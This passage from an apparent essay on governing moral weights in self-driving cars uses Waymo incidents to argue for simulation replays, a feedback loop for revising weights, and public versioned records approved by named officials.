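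A near miss in San Francisco is a better candidate. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a father's account of a robotaxi that stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell on a crossing. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. A higher weight for children might have made the car stop sooner, but so might better prediction of toddlers' falls. Improving the prediction is the better remedy because it needs no moral weight.

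Other failures occur when the car fails to recognise a situation or breaks a rule. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Giving road workers a high weight does little to protect them if the car doesn't detect that it is entering a construction site.

A recall can also fail to solve the problem. By November 2025, Waymo had installed new software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the new software was in place. The problem clearly continued, but this doesn't prove that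 the software had no effect, since the cars had a year in which to make further mistakes. After any change to a catalogue, engineers should rerun every test, including those for entries that nobody meant to change.

To separate the possible causes, engineers could replay each incident in simulation three times:

1. Give the car perfect information about who was there and how they were moving.
2. Restore the original information, but let the car brake as early and as hard as it physically could.
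3. Restore the original braking too, and vary the moral weight across its plausible range.

If only the third replay prevents the harm, the panel should review the entry. In the Tempe crash, the first replay would probably have prevented the harm.

These incidents are too few and too varied to show how often weights matter. Crash reports are also a poor way to find a bad weight, because if the weight for cyclists is too low, cars may pass thousands of them slightly too closely without hitting anyone. The panel therefore also needs passing distances from ordinary trips and complaints from cyclists.

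### Who may change an entry

Gros and colleagues propose revising a car's ethics through a "Socio-Technological Feedback Loop", which consists of four connected loops:

- In the design loop, researchers turn public preferences into rules for the car.
- In the governance loop, authorities keep those rules within legal and moral limits.
- In the development loop, engineers build the system and check that it meets the rules.
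- In the operation loop, people adapt the system to the place where it drives and report what they learn to the other loops.

In their earlier work on moral attributes, Gros and colleagues gave overall control to a "moral authority", typically a legislature or another governing body. They also required weights that people can understand and update.

The researchers' next step is to show participants simulated decisions and the reasons for them, such as which attributes counted most. If people keep objecting to decisions about responsibility, for example, the researchers might change how the formula handles it or add a new attribute. The reasons let people judge more than the outcome, but a plausible explanation may also lead them to accept a bad decision. Researchers could test for this by showing half the participants the opposite decision with an equally good explanation. If both groups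 approve, their approval is weak evidence that either decision is good.

The loop is still a plan, and it doesn't specify how far opinion must shift before a weight should change. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or something else. A cautious rule would be to change a weight only if both the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the usual week-to-week variation and people can give a reason for the difference. The panel also shouldn't change a weight after one shocking crash unless the replays show that the weight mattered.

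This caution will sometimes delay a good change. The authority therefore needs the power to suspend a dangerous entry immediately and return to the previous version, which is possible only if someone has kept it. Software engineers use version control, a record of every change and who made it, and a catalogue needs the same. A public record might look like this invented example:

| Item | Record |
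|---|---|
| Version | 1.3, replacing 1.2 |
| Change | Cyclist weight falls from 2 to 1 on narrow roads with oncoming traffic |
| Reason | Changing the weight by 10% altered about 12% of decisions, and the panel has no survey answers about such roads |
| Tests | Engineers reran all paired scenes and found no forbidden distinctions |
| Objection | Two cyclists on the panel say the change removes protection where riders need it most |
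| Approval | Name of the responsible official at the transport authority, with the date |
| Next review | In six months, after a survey about narrow roads |

Because the official is named, an injured cyclist or a court knows whom to question. Manufacturers could propose changes to the catalogue but not make them, even as part of an update that fixes something else.
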